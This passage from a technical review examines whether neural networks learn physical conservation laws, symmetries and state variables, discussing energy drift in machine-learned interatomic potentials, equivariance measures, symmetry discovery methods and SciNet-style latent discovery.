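| Two gravitating bodies | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Players learning a matching game | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The neural ODE gave the best forward predictions on 11 of the 17 datasets and the best backward ones on 13. Botev and colleagues found that when the Hamiltonian network learned a system well, its long predictions varied less in quality. They did not establish why it did worse on average. One possible reason is that Hamilton's equations hold only in suitable coordinates, and a network that starts from images has to find those coordinates first.

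### Counting conserved quantities

A Hamiltonian network guarantees one conserved function, but a planet's orbit has three. Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, describe a method that counts conserved quantities from a trajectory without knowing the equations of motion. If $N$ numbers describe the state, each state is a point in an $N$-dimensional space called phase space. Every independent conserved quantity removes one dimension from the set of states that the system can reach. If the trajectory fills a set of dimension $s$, the number of conserved quantities is

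$$n = N - s.$$

For a mass on a spring, the state is its position and velocity, so $N = 2$. With suitable units, the trajectory in phase space is a circle, which has dimension 1. There is therefore $2 - 1 = 1$ conserved quantity, the energy.

For a planet moving in a plane around a fixed Sun, the state consists of two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates, so $N = 4$. The planet repeats the same ellipse, so its trajectory is again a closed curve of dimension 1, and there are $4 - 1 = 3$ conserved quantities. These are the energy, the angular momentum and the direction of the ellipse's long axis. Together they determine the ellipse and the direction of travel, and a fourth number gives the planet's position along the ellipse.

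The third quantity depends on the exact force law. If the force falls off as $1/r^{2+\epsilon}$ for small nonzero $\epsilon$, the ellipse slowly turns, the trajectory spreads over a two-dimensional surface, and the number of conserved quantities drops to 2. Liu and Tegmark's method detected this change after roughly $1/\epsilon$ orbits. Checking that the ellipse's axis stays fixed would therefore be a stricter test of a learned orbit model than checking its energy, although a network that only continues ellipses would also pass.

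The recorded trajectory is a finite list of points, so the method has to estimate its dimension. It adds random noise to the recorded states and trains a network to move them back. The network can undo only the part of each displacement that points away from the trajectory, so the corrected points remain spread out along it. The number of directions with almost no spread is the number of conserved quantities. The count was right for all five systems that Liu and Tegmark tried, and symbolic regression found formulas for 10 of the 13 quantities.

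But the method counts every quantity that stays constant on the trajectory it is given. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) normally conserves only its energy. When Liu and Tegmark started both arms at about 65 degrees, the motion repeated itself and the count rose to 3. The two extra quantities are conserved on that particular orbit, but not for double pendulums in general. *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022) avoids this problem by working from the differential equations instead of a single trajectory, but it needs those equations as input.

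Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021), in *Noether Networks*, instead look for quantities that help a network predict. Noether's theorem links conserved quantities to symmetries. A Noether network makes a first prediction, measures how much a learned function $g$ changes along it, adjusts its weights to reduce that change, and predicts again. Training chooses $g$ to make the second prediction accurate. This rules out trivial choices such as $g = 5$, which never changes and so can't improve the prediction.

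Alet and colleagues searched over formulas for the energy of a simulated pendulum and found $p^2 - 2.99\cos q$. The true energy is proportional to $p^2 - 3\cos q$ plus a constant. Using the formula they found reduced the prediction error from 0.0563 to 0.0423, compared with 0.0422 for the true formula. For a spring, the error fell only from 0.0174 to 0.0165. They also found the energy of a real pendulum despite its friction, because the method encourages conservation without enforcing it. On video of objects sliding down a ramp, where a neural network represented the conserved quantity $g$, the improvement was modest.

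### Forces between atoms

Conservation matters in practice when chemists simulate molecules and materials. A simulation calculates the force on each atom, advances the atoms' positions by about a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds) and repeats this up to millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train networks to approximate their results.

In the calculations that supply the training data, the forces are the slopes of an energy $V$ that depends on where the atoms are: $\mathbf f_j = -\partial V/\partial \mathbf r_j$. A network can learn $V$ and differentiate it, or it can output the forces directly. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that differentiating takes two to three times as much computation as direct prediction, and that direct models sometimes have lower test errors. *Orb* (2024), which introduced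 a direct model, accepts that forces derived from an energy describe atoms better in principle, but argues that the best learned model need not derive them that way.

The difference shows up when atoms move and then return to where they started. If the forces come from an energy, the work they do between two arrangements is the difference in $V$, so the work around any closed loop is zero:

$$W = \oint \sum_j \mathbf f_j \cdot d\mathbf r_j = 0.$$

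A network that predicts forces directly is not guaranteed to conserve energy. Suppose the true force on a particle of mass 1 is $(-x, -y)$, a pull towards the centre, and the network adds a small error of $0.01\,(-y, x)$, which points around the centre. At distance 1, the error is 1 per cent of the force. A particle circling anticlockwise at that distance with speed 1 has an energy of 1, and the error adds $2\pi \times 0.01 \approx 0.063$ on the first lap. No potential energy function $V(x, y)$ can produce the error force, because $V$ would need a different value each time the particle returned to the same point.

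Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured the effect in liquid water. When forces come from an energy, moving atom A changes the force on atom B in the same way that moving B changes the force on A. The asymmetry $\lambda$ measures departures from this symmetry, and ranges from 0 if it always holds to 1 if the forces have no conservative part. They also calculated the work done around one loop, in which a single water molecule rotated and changed shape, and ran simulations at constant energy, where the temperature should fluctuate but not drift. The table covers four direct-force models.

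| Model | Asymmetry $\lambda$ | Work around the loop (meV) | Heating in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET-NC | 0.004 | 132 | 7 degrees per picosecond |
| ORB | 0.015 | 15 | About 70 degrees per picosecond |
| Equiformer | 0.017 | −241 | Similar to PET-NC |
| SOAP-BPNN-NC | 0.032 | −410 | Extremely large |

The models that derived forces from an energy did no work around the loop and showed no steady heating. Among the others, ORB did the least work but heated the water ten times faster than PET-NC, so the work around a single loop doesn't reliably predict heating in a simulation. Even PET-NC's water would pass its boiling point within about 11 picoseconds.

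ORB was at a disadvantage because it had not trained on this water data. But its simulations of graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium also heated up, while those of two models that derive forces from an energy stayed stable. Bigi and colleagues describe both of these models as less accurate than ORB.

*MatCalc* (2026) compares two versions of a later Orb model, one that predicts forces directly and one that derives them from an energy. In silicon, the total energy rose by 4.5 meV per atom per picosecond with the direct version, enough to warm the crystal by roughly 17 degrees, but drifted by less than 0.0001 meV with the other. The effect on accuracy depended on the property being calculated. The two versions were equally accurate on heat capacity, but the direct one had six times the error on thermal conductivity.

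### Repairs and their limits

Most simulations hold the temperature constant with a thermostat, a rule that adjusts the atoms' velocities. A thermostat can remove the extra heat, but Bigi and colleagues found that it also distorts the results. A thermostat that acted on each atom separately held PET-NC's temperature to within about 0.1 degrees but slowed the diffusion of molecules about fivefold. A gentler one, which adjusted all the velocities together, kept the average temperature with ORB within a degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

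Rescaling the velocities to keep the total energy constant had the same problem. The energy was still distributed wrongly among the atoms, with hydrogen and oxygen settling at different temperatures. *Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps* (2026) describes a more careful correction, which makes the smallest change to the momenta that preserves both energy and angular momentum after each large time step. This correction also fixes only totals, so the temperatures of the different elements still need checking.

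Bigi and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of force. A single network predicts direct forces at every step, and every eighth step the simulation applies a correction based on forces derived from an energy. This gave results almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation and took only about 20 per cent longer than using direct forces alone. The simulation became unstable when it applied the correction every 16 steps. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) extends the idea by training a small direct-force model to imitate a larger conservative one.

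Direct forces can also speed up training. Bigi and colleagues first trained a network on direct forces, then fine-tuned it to derive forces from its energy. It matched the accuracy of a conservative model in about a third of the training time. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to train a 730-million-parameter model. They found that direct-force models often did worse than conservative ones in practical calculations, such as predicting crystal vibrations, even when their test errors were equal or better. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) reports that a plain transformer conserved energy after fine-tuning on derived forces, while the energy of a direct-force model drifted.

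More training data should make directly predicted forces more nearly conservative, since the forces in the data are conservative. But conservation is hard to learn from examples because it depends on how each force changes as each atom moves. For 30 atoms, these slopes form a 90 by 90 table in which 4,005 pairs of entries must match, and checking them during training takes too much computation.

A model that derives its forces from an energy can still fail to conserve energy if that energy isn't smooth. Some models consider only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours, so the energy jumps slightly when one neighbour replaces another. *Orb-v3* (2025) reports that such a limit spoiled conservation even in a version that derived its forces from an energy. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) found the same fault in another model and removed it by making the choice of neighbours change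 gradually. Insufficient training can also matter. In *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), an under-trained copy of a model drifted more than a hundred times as much as the fully trained one.

*Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (Fu, Wood and colleagues, 2025) proposes energy conservation in simulation as a standard test. Among the models that passed, a lower test error was a better sign of accurate physical properties. The test is therefore a useful filter, but it checks whether a model conserves its own learned energy, which may be wrong, as it may be in a Hamiltonian network.

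Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, calculate how fast the true energy changes when a simulation uses approximate forces:

$$\frac{dH_{\text{ref}}}{dt} = \sum_i \mathbf v_i \cdot \big(\mathbf F_i^{\text{approx}} - \mathbf F_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the energy according to the reference calculation, and $\mathbf v_i$ is an atom's velocity. Only the part of a force error along the atom's motion adds or removes energy, because the part at right angles does no work. In simulations of a lithium surface touching a battery electrolyte, one direction of motion gave an 11.6 per cent larger maximum force error than another but a 36.1 per cent smaller change in $H_{\text{ref}}$.

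Kang and colleagues also simulated a spring of stiffness 1.18 using an approximate spring of stiffness 1, which they corrected with a constant force updated from time to time. Between updates, the approximate spring conserved its own energy exactly, and the force error never exceeded their set limit. The true energy still rose by 52 per cent on average, because the work done by the remaining errors accumulated across updates.

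## Do networks learn the symmetries of physics from data?

Many conserved quantities come from symmetries. A symmetry of a law is a change to the system, such as rotating all of it, that leaves the law the same. Suppose two bodies of mass 1 sit at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, in units where $G=1$. They are 2 apart, so gravity pulls the first with a force of $(-0.25, 0)$. Rotating the whole system anticlockwise by 90 degrees moves the bodies to $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the force on the first rotates with them to become $(0,-0.25)$.

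The size of the force is unchanged, so it is invariant under rotation. The force vector has turned with the bodies, so it is equivariant. If $R$ is the rotation and $f$ a function of the positions $x$, invariance means $f(Rx) = f(x)$ and equivariance means $f(Rx) = R f(x)$. An orbit predictor that follows Newton's law must be equivariant, so rotating its input must rotate its prediction by the same angle.

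### What Noether's theorem requires

Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that certain symmetries come with conserved quantities. The theorem has two main conditions. First, the equations of motion must follow from an action, which assigns a single number to each possible trajectory. In simple mechanics, the action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over time. Second, the symmetry must leave the action unchanged and must be continuous, meaning that it can be applied in arbitrarily small steps, as a rotation can but a mirror reflection can't. Symmetry under shifts in time then gives conservation of energy, shifts in space give conservation of momentum, and rotations give conservation of angular momentum.

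The case of rotation takes only a few lines. Turning a planet's position through a small angle $\delta$ moves it from $(x,y)$ to $(x-\delta y,\, y+\delta x)$, which changes its potential energy $V$ by

$$\delta\left(x\frac{\partial V}{\partial y} - y\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\right) = -\delta\,(xF_y - yF_x),$$

because the force is minus the slope of $V$. The last bracket is the torque, the rate at which angular momentum changes. If rotation leaves $V$ unchanged, the torque is zero and angular momentum stays constant.

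This argument applies only if the forces come from a potential energy, and an equivariant network's forces may not. Drag, $F = -kv$, rotates with the velocity, so it is equivariant, but it steadily reduces angular momentum. The error force $0.01\,(-y,x)$ from the discussion of atomic models is also equivariant under rotation, and it adds energy and angular momentum on every lap. A network that predicts forces directly can therefore have perfect rotational symmetry and still show energy drift.

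### Measuring learned equivariance

The simplest test rotates the input before running the network, then compares the result with rotating the output afterwards. The gap between the two is the equivariance error:

$$E = \lVert f(Rx) - R f(x)\rVert.$$

Suppose the true force on a particle is $(-x,-y)$ and a network predicts $(-x,-1.1y)$. At $(1,0)$ the network predicts $(-1,0)$. A quarter-turn moves the particle to $(0,1)$, where the network predicts $(0,-1.1)$, but rotating its first prediction by the same quarter-turn gives $(0,-1)$, a difference of 0.1. For a rotation through angle $t$, the difference is $0.1\,|\sin t|$. This is zero for a half-turn, so a test that used only half-turns would miss the error.

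Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid choosing an angle by measuring how quickly the gap opens as the rotation begins. With $R_t$ for a rotation through angle $t$, the Lie derivative is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} R_t^{-1} f(R_t x).$$

In the example, the Lie derivative at the point $(1,0)$ is $(0,-0.1)$. The local equivariance error is the squared length of the Lie derivative, averaged over the data and divided by the number of outputs. For this single point, that gives $0.01/2 = 0.005$. If the Lie derivative is zero at every possible input, the network is equivariant under large rotations too, because a large rotation is a series of small ones.

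The Lie derivative also divides the error among a network's layers. If layer $h$ feeds into layer $f$, then

$$\mathcal{L}(f\circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + df\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

where $df$ describes how $f$ passes on small changes in its input. Suppose the first layer of the example stretches $y$ by a factor of 1.1 and the second reverses both signs. The first layer has an error of $(0,0.1)$. The second adds no error but reverses the sign, giving $(0,-0.1)$ as before.

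Errors from different layers can also cancel. If a third layer shrank $y$ by the same factor, the whole network would be equivariant, even though two of its layers were not. Gruver and colleagues compare the lengths of the layers' contributions, so their breakdown would still show both errors.

### Image classifiers and aliasing

Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so shifting the image should shift their activations, a property called translation equivariance. Researchers had long linked the success of these networks to this property. In 2022, Gruver and colleagues measured 410 trained image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant, whatever their design. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than vision transformers, which don't have this property built in, and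 the transformers were often more equivariant after training.

They traced much of the error to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a pixel grid appears as a false, coarser pattern. On a row of 8 pixels, for example, a wave with 6 cycles can give the same values as a wave with 2 cycles. The false wave moves left when the real one moves right. Convolutional networks cause aliasing when they reduce an image's resolution and when they replace negative activations with zero, which creates new fine detail. In vision transformers, the largest error came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches.

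More training data, larger models and better training reduced equivariance error more than an anti-aliasing filter did. But the classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for medical images unlike those in training. A learned symmetry may therefore weaken out of distribution, where a physical law would still hold.

A more recent experiment found that networks can apply some learned symmetries beyond the range they were trained on. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points, and added transformed copies of the training examples (data augmentation). The transformers learned to ignore rotations, shifts and changes of size from relatively few copies. They could also ignore larger transformations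 of these kinds than any in training, though they did less well with shifts. They needed many more copies to learn to ignore transformations that distort angles.

The attention mechanism may explain why rotations are easy. An attention head scores two points $x_i$ and $x_j$ by $x_i^{\top} B x_j$, where $B$ is a learned matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, the score depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them, which rotation doesn't change. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues rotated test shapes, the trained network's attention patterns stayed almost the same.

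### Finding a symmetry nobody specified

These tests require the researcher to name a symmetry first. Two other methods search for one, and both describe a continuous symmetry by its generator, a matrix $H$ that gives its smallest steps. A small step of size $\epsilon$ moves $x$ to $x + \epsilon Hx$. For rotation in a plane,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and repeating the small step produces every possible rotation.

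Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, find generators from a trained network. If the network's output $F$ is invariant, a small step along the symmetry leaves it unchanged, so at every data point

$$\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,H_{ij}\,x_j = 0.$$

We can compute the slopes of $F$ from the network, so the only unknowns are the entries of $H$. Suppose a network has learned $F = x^2 + y^2$. The point $(1,0)$ gives $H_{11}=0$, the point $(0,1)$ gives $H_{22}=0$, and the point $(1,1)$ gives $H_{12} = -H_{21}$, so $H$ must be a multiple of the rotation generator. A real network satisfies the equations only approximately, and the remaining error measures how far the network is from exact invariance.

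LieGG recovered five-dimensional rotational symmetry from a network trained on a function with that symmetry. On images of rotated digits, it found a rotation mixed with some stretching and shearing in a small network, and a cleaner rotation in a deeper one. The method assumes that the symmetry is continuous and acts on the input through a matrix. For images, Moskalev and colleagues also restricted the search to $2\times2$ matrices acting on the pixel coordinates.

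*Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* (Yang, Walters and colleagues, 2023) introduced LieGAN, which searches the data for symmetries instead. One part of the program draws random transformations built from its current generators and applies them to the training examples. A second part, a neural network, learns to distinguish the transformed examples from the originals. The first part adjusts its generators until the second can no longer tell the two sets apart. A penalty discourages the trivial answer of leaving the data unchanged.

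For two equal masses in nearly circular orbits, LieGAN found a rotation generator with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the correct one. Building the discovered symmetry into a prediction network cut its squared error on a shifted test set from 0.085 to 0.000064. With the exact symmetry, the error was 0.0000095. On simulated particle collisions, LieGAN approximately recovered the six generators of the Lorentz group, which consists of the rotations and changes of velocity in special relativity. Yang and colleagues had allowed seven generators, and the seventh scaled all the inputs by about the same amount, which is not a Lorentz transformation.

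LieGAN needs more guidance than the word "discovery" suggests. The researchers have to specify the maximum number of generators and how a transformation acts on inputs and outputs. In the main orbit test, they restricted it to transforming each body's position and momentum separately and in the same plane. *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2023) extends the method to symmetries that become linear only after a network changes the coordinates.

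A symmetry of the law can also be missing from the data. If every recorded orbit had its long axis pointing the same way, rotated orbits would be easy to tell from the recorded ones, and LieGAN might reject rotation even though gravity has no preferred direction. Because LieGAN examines the data, it can find a symmetry without showing that any particular orbit predictor has learned it. LieGG addresses that question by examining the predictor itself.

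### Build the symmetry in, or learn it from scale?

If a symmetry is already known, designers can build it into a network or let the network learn it from transformed copies of the training data, such as rotated ones, which is called data augmentation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared the two on simulations of 3 to 10 rigid objects that fall and collide. They used an equivariant transformer, which had symmetry under rotations, shifts and reflections built in, and a transformer without it. The equivariant transformer did much better when there was little data, but the other caught up when it was trained with augmentation for enough passes through the data.

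With abundant data, the equivariant transformer's error was about half that of the non-equivariant transformer for the same amount of computation. In the fitted curves, its advantage was a factor of 2.3 at the smallest compute budget and 1.8 at the largest, but the uncertainties are too wide to tell whether the advantage shrinks. Brehmer and colleagues measured computation by counting theoretical arithmetic operations. Equivariant networks often use hardware less efficiently, so the advantage in training time could be smaller.

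In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. They fitted the error to $C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation, and found a gap between the networks that grows with scale.

| Network | Rotational symmetry | $\gamma$ | Error reduction from ten times the computation |
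|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph network | Learned | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Built in | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Built in | 0.403 | 60% |

They conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the network to discover. But the three networks with built-in symmetry differ from one another far more than EGNN differs from the plain network. GemNet-OC combines information from four atoms at a time, and eSEN represents directions in finer detail. Increasing that detail also made eSEN's error fall faster, although every version was equivariant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from richer descriptions of geometry, which equivariant designs happen to use.

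Other researchers have measured how much imperfect symmetry costs an unconstrained network. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, rotate each input many times, turn the predictions back and average them. The average is equivariant, and the squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{total error} = \text{error of the average} + \text{spread around the average}.$$

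Suppose a network predicts one force component for the same system in two orientations, and the predictions are 0.9 and 1.3 after being rotated back to a common orientation. If the true value is 1, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.05. The average prediction, 1.1, has a squared error of 0.01, and the spread of the two predictions around that average adds the other 0.04. Imperfect symmetry therefore causes 80 per cent of the mean squared error in this example.

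In a real force-predicting network, the share fell to 0.1 per cent within 10,000 training steps. For a protein generator, it was still about 6 per cent at its worst after a million steps. Shen and colleagues argue that the penalty is small enough for unconstrained networks to have the advantage in training time, since equivariant ones can run 10 to 100 times slower. But their measure covers only the spread. An equivariant network might also have a smaller error in the first part, which would explain why Brehmer's team found a twofold advantage.

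The measured symmetry errors of atomic models are sometimes larger. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested PET, a transformer-based model trained on randomly rotated structures. The median ratio of symmetry error to total error was 10 per cent for energy, 31 per cent for directly predicted forces and 26 per cent for stress. These ratios use unsquared errors, so the 31 per cent for forces corresponds to roughly 10 per cent on the squared scale that Shen's team used.

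PET also had trouble with some targets, such as a quantity that changes sign under mirror reflection. It made almost no progress on this quantity for about 120 passes through the data, then learned it quickly. Another difficult target was the part of a molecule's electron density that varies most rapidly with direction. PET never learned this and instead predicted values near zero, which lowered its equivariance error because zero is the same in every orientation. A low equivariance error is therefore meaningful only if the predictions are also accurate. Giving PET more detailed directional inputs solved the problem without building in rotational symmetry.

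*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that models with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 on its own measure of equivariance, while the unconstrained PET, ORB and AllScaip models scored near zero. Domina's results suggest that a model with such a low score can still have a fairly small physical error. Some models with built-in rotational symmetry lacked built-in reflection symmetry and made measurable errors on mirror images.

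Exact symmetry is hard to reach by data augmentation alone. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026) analyses a linear model and finds that the symmetry error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of random rotations, so making the error ten times smaller would take about a hundred times as many rotations. Building the symmetry into the network is safer for a long simulation that needs it to be exact, though for a single prediction the remaining symmetry error may matter less than the network's other errors.

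### How far a symmetry narrows down the law

Even perfect rotational symmetry leaves many possible laws. For a planet moving around a fixed Sun, suppose the force depends only on position. Symmetry under rotations and reflections then requires

$$\vec F = -g(r)\,\frac{\vec r}{r}$$

for some function $g$ of the distance $r$. This is a large reduction, from two unknown functions of two coordinates to one function of one distance. But $g$ could be $1/r^2$, $1/r^3$ or $r$, since every central force has this symmetry. Christou and colleagues' pairwise orbit network had rotation built into part of its design and still failed badly when a second planet appeared.

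A different symmetry would constrain the law of gravity more tightly. Enlarging an orbit by a factor of $s$ and stretching the time it takes by a factor of $s^{3/2}$ reduces the acceleration by a factor of $s^2$. The new orbit therefore obeys the same law only if $g(sr) = g(r)/s^2$, which makes $g$ proportional to $1/r^2$. This is the symmetry behind Kepler's third law. LieGAN's orbit test could not have found it, because its matrices transform positions and momenta but not time. A predictor that respected this scaling as well as rotation and reflection would have the right form of the force for a single fixed star, but it would still have to learn from the data how strong the pull is and how it depends on the star's mass.

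## Can a narrow internal layer make a network find physical variables?

A law of force relates particular variables, such as distance and mass, and in most of the experiments so far researchers chose those variables before training began. Suppose instead that a network receives raw observations and must pass all the information it uses for prediction through a layer of two or three numbers, called latents. The most compact way to predict well may then be for the latents to store the quantities that govern the system. Narrowing the messages in a graph network relies on the same idea.

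### SciNet

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) tests this with a network called SciNet. An encoder turns an observation into numbers called latents, and a decoder uses the latents to answer a question. The decoder never receives the observation, so the latents must contain everything it needs from it. For a particle moving at constant speed, the observation could be its first few seconds of motion and the question could be where it will be at time $t$. Two latents are enough, one for the starting position and one for the speed.

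Training also penalises the latents in a way that favours independent ones. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from that distribution. Apart from a constant, the cost is

$$\text{squared error} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log\sigma_i^2 - 1\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A latent that always has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 costs nothing and carries no information. One with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.1 costs about $2.3\beta$. Training therefore tends to switch off latents that don't improve the answers.

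In the best-known test, SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum over five seconds and predicted its position at any time up to ten seconds. The simulation used the equation for a damped spring. The spring constant $\kappa$ and the damping $b$ varied between examples, while the mass, amplitude and starting phase stayed the same. After training, one of SciNet's three latents varied almost linearly with $b$, another almost linearly with $\kappa$, and the third stayed nearly constant. The typical prediction error was below 2 per cent of the amplitude.

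Iten and colleagues describe what SciNet found as both the spring constant and the frequency. This experiment can hardly distinguish the two, because damping changed the frequency by at most 2.5 per cent, and without damping the frequency is proportional to $\sqrt\kappa$, which is nearly linear in $\kappa$ over the range they used, 5 to 10.

### Earth and Mars seen from the Sun

For the planets, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth on one date, and predicted both directions for up to 50 weeks. The data were simulated weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime, with circular orbits. SciNet had two latents, and each had to change by a constant amount every week. The typical error was below 0.4 per cent of a full circle. The latents were linear combinations of the two planets' angles as seen from the Sun, even though the data contained only angles seen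 from Earth.

Much of this answer came from the constant-step rule. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, so its direction doesn't change at a constant rate. Seen from the Sun, Earth moves 6.90 degrees a week and Mars 3.67. The sum of their angles grows by 10.57 degrees a week and the difference by 3.23, so these combinations also satisfy the rule. With circular orbits, the Sun-centred angles and their linear combinations are essentially the only smooth coordinates that satisfy it.

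Iten and colleagues write that SciNet had no prior information about the specific systems, but the rule suits circular orbits very well. The real Mars speeds up and slows down, and can be as much as 11 degrees ahead of or behind where a steady rate would put it. The researchers acknowledge that some systems may have no representation with such a simple rule. The latents also contain no forces, so SciNet found convenient coordinates for the planets but not the law that governs their motion.

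The researchers fixed the number of latents at two for the planets. For quantum bits, they trained networks with more and more latents, and the prediction error stopped dropping at two latents for one quantum bit and six for a pair. Describing these systems in quantum theory requires the same numbers of parameters.

They also proved that if the decoder is smooth, a network needs at least as many latents as there are independent quantities that the answers depend on. Without smoothness, one latent could encode all of them. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.27 and 0.58 gives 0.2578, which contains both numbers.

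### Counting state variables from video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, tried to find the number of state variables from video alone. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network to predict what comes next from two consecutive frames, using a fairly wide latent layer. One frame would show positions but not velocities.
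2. Estimate the dimension of the set that the latent vectors fill, by measuring distances between neighbouring vectors. If the set has dimension $d$, doubling the search distance multiplies the number of neighbours by about $2^d$, so by 4 in two dimensions and 16 in four.
3. Train a second network to compress the latent vectors into that many numbers.

The method doesn't simply shrink the first network's layer until the network fails, because the reconstructed images start to deteriorate before the layer reaches the right size (Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2024, *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*).

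A double pendulum has four state variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. Chen and colleagues estimated 4.71, with a spread of only 0.03. The table compares their estimates with those from a rerun by Zhang and colleagues and from Zhang's own network, whose training penalises latents that change abruptly. Nobody knows the true number for the air dancer (an inflatable figure blown by a fan) or the flames, and for these Chen's estimate is the whole number that Columbia Engineering (2022) announced.

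| System | True number | Chen's estimate | Zhang's rerun | Zhang's smooth network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Double pendulum with a spring for one arm | 6 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer | Unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Flames | Unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

Ordinary rounding would give 5 for both double pendulums. Lipson, who worked on both projects, told Columbia Engineering that the team thought 4.7 was close enough to the true 4. Rounding to the nearest even number would give the correct 4 and 6. An even number makes sense for pendulums because every position comes with a velocity, but the count would then rely on some knowledge of mechanics. There is less reason to expect an even number for flames.

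The smooth network came much closer to the true values. Zhang and colleagues credit the smoothness penalty, but they also used a different method to estimate the dimension, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The estimates for flames range from 8 to 24, which is a reason to distrust the estimate for any system whose dimension isn't already known.

Knowing how many variables there are also doesn't reveal what they are. Two of the four latents for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. Chen's team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, and nothing matched well. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones. Kramer points out in *Learning state variables for physical systems* that the discovered variables have no units and that an expert still has to work out what they mean.

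### Why the latents can differ from textbook variables

Variables are identifiable if the data fix them uniquely, and accurate prediction doesn't do this for latents. Take a mass on a spring with position $x$ and velocity $v$, in units where a quarter of a period turns $(x, v)$ into $(v, -x)$. One network might store $x$ and $v$, and another might store

$$a = x + v, \qquad b = x - v.$$

For the second network, the same step turns $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. If $x = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the first network predicts $(1, -0.5)$. The second starts from $(1.5, -0.5)$, moves to $(0.5, 1.5)$ and converts back to $x = (0.5+1.5)/2 = 1$ and $v = (0.5-1.5)/2 = -0.5$. The predictions are identical, so prediction error can't distinguish the two pairs of variables. A network could also store $x$ and $v + x^3$, because subtracting $x^3$ recovers $v$.

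The recoding does have to be invertible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that kinetic and potential energy could describe a pendulum just as well as its angle and angular velocity do, but the two energies are the same whichever way the pendulum is swinging, so they leave out part of the state.

The same problem affects JEPAs (joint-embedding predictive architectures), the family of latent-predicting networks that includes V-JEPA. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that if an encoder $f(x)$ and a predictor $p(z)$ have zero error, so do $Af(x)$ and $A\,p(A^{-1}z)$ for any invertible matrix $A$.

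Requiring the latents to be independent helps identify the physical parameters in some cases. Suppose two parameters are each −1 or 1 at random, independently of each other. Their sum and difference are not independent, because a sum of 2 means the difference is 0. Independence favours the original parameters over this mixture. But if both parameters instead follow the same normal distribution, their sum and difference are also independent, so the requirement cannot rule out the mixture.

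Curved recodings make the problem worse. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that for any set of independent latents with a probability density, infinitely many models that mix those latents together produce exactly the same distribution of observations. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the proof ignores the structure of real data, so a particular network might still learn the separate variables in practice.

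SciNet's pendulum result therefore depends on its training data as well as on the penalty. Iten and colleagues varied $\kappa$ and $b$ separately and state that their results assume uncorrelated sampling. If stiff springs had usually come with strong damping, the penalty could have favoured other variables.

### What restores uniqueness

Several recent papers prove that extra assumptions narrow the choice, though each leaves something open:

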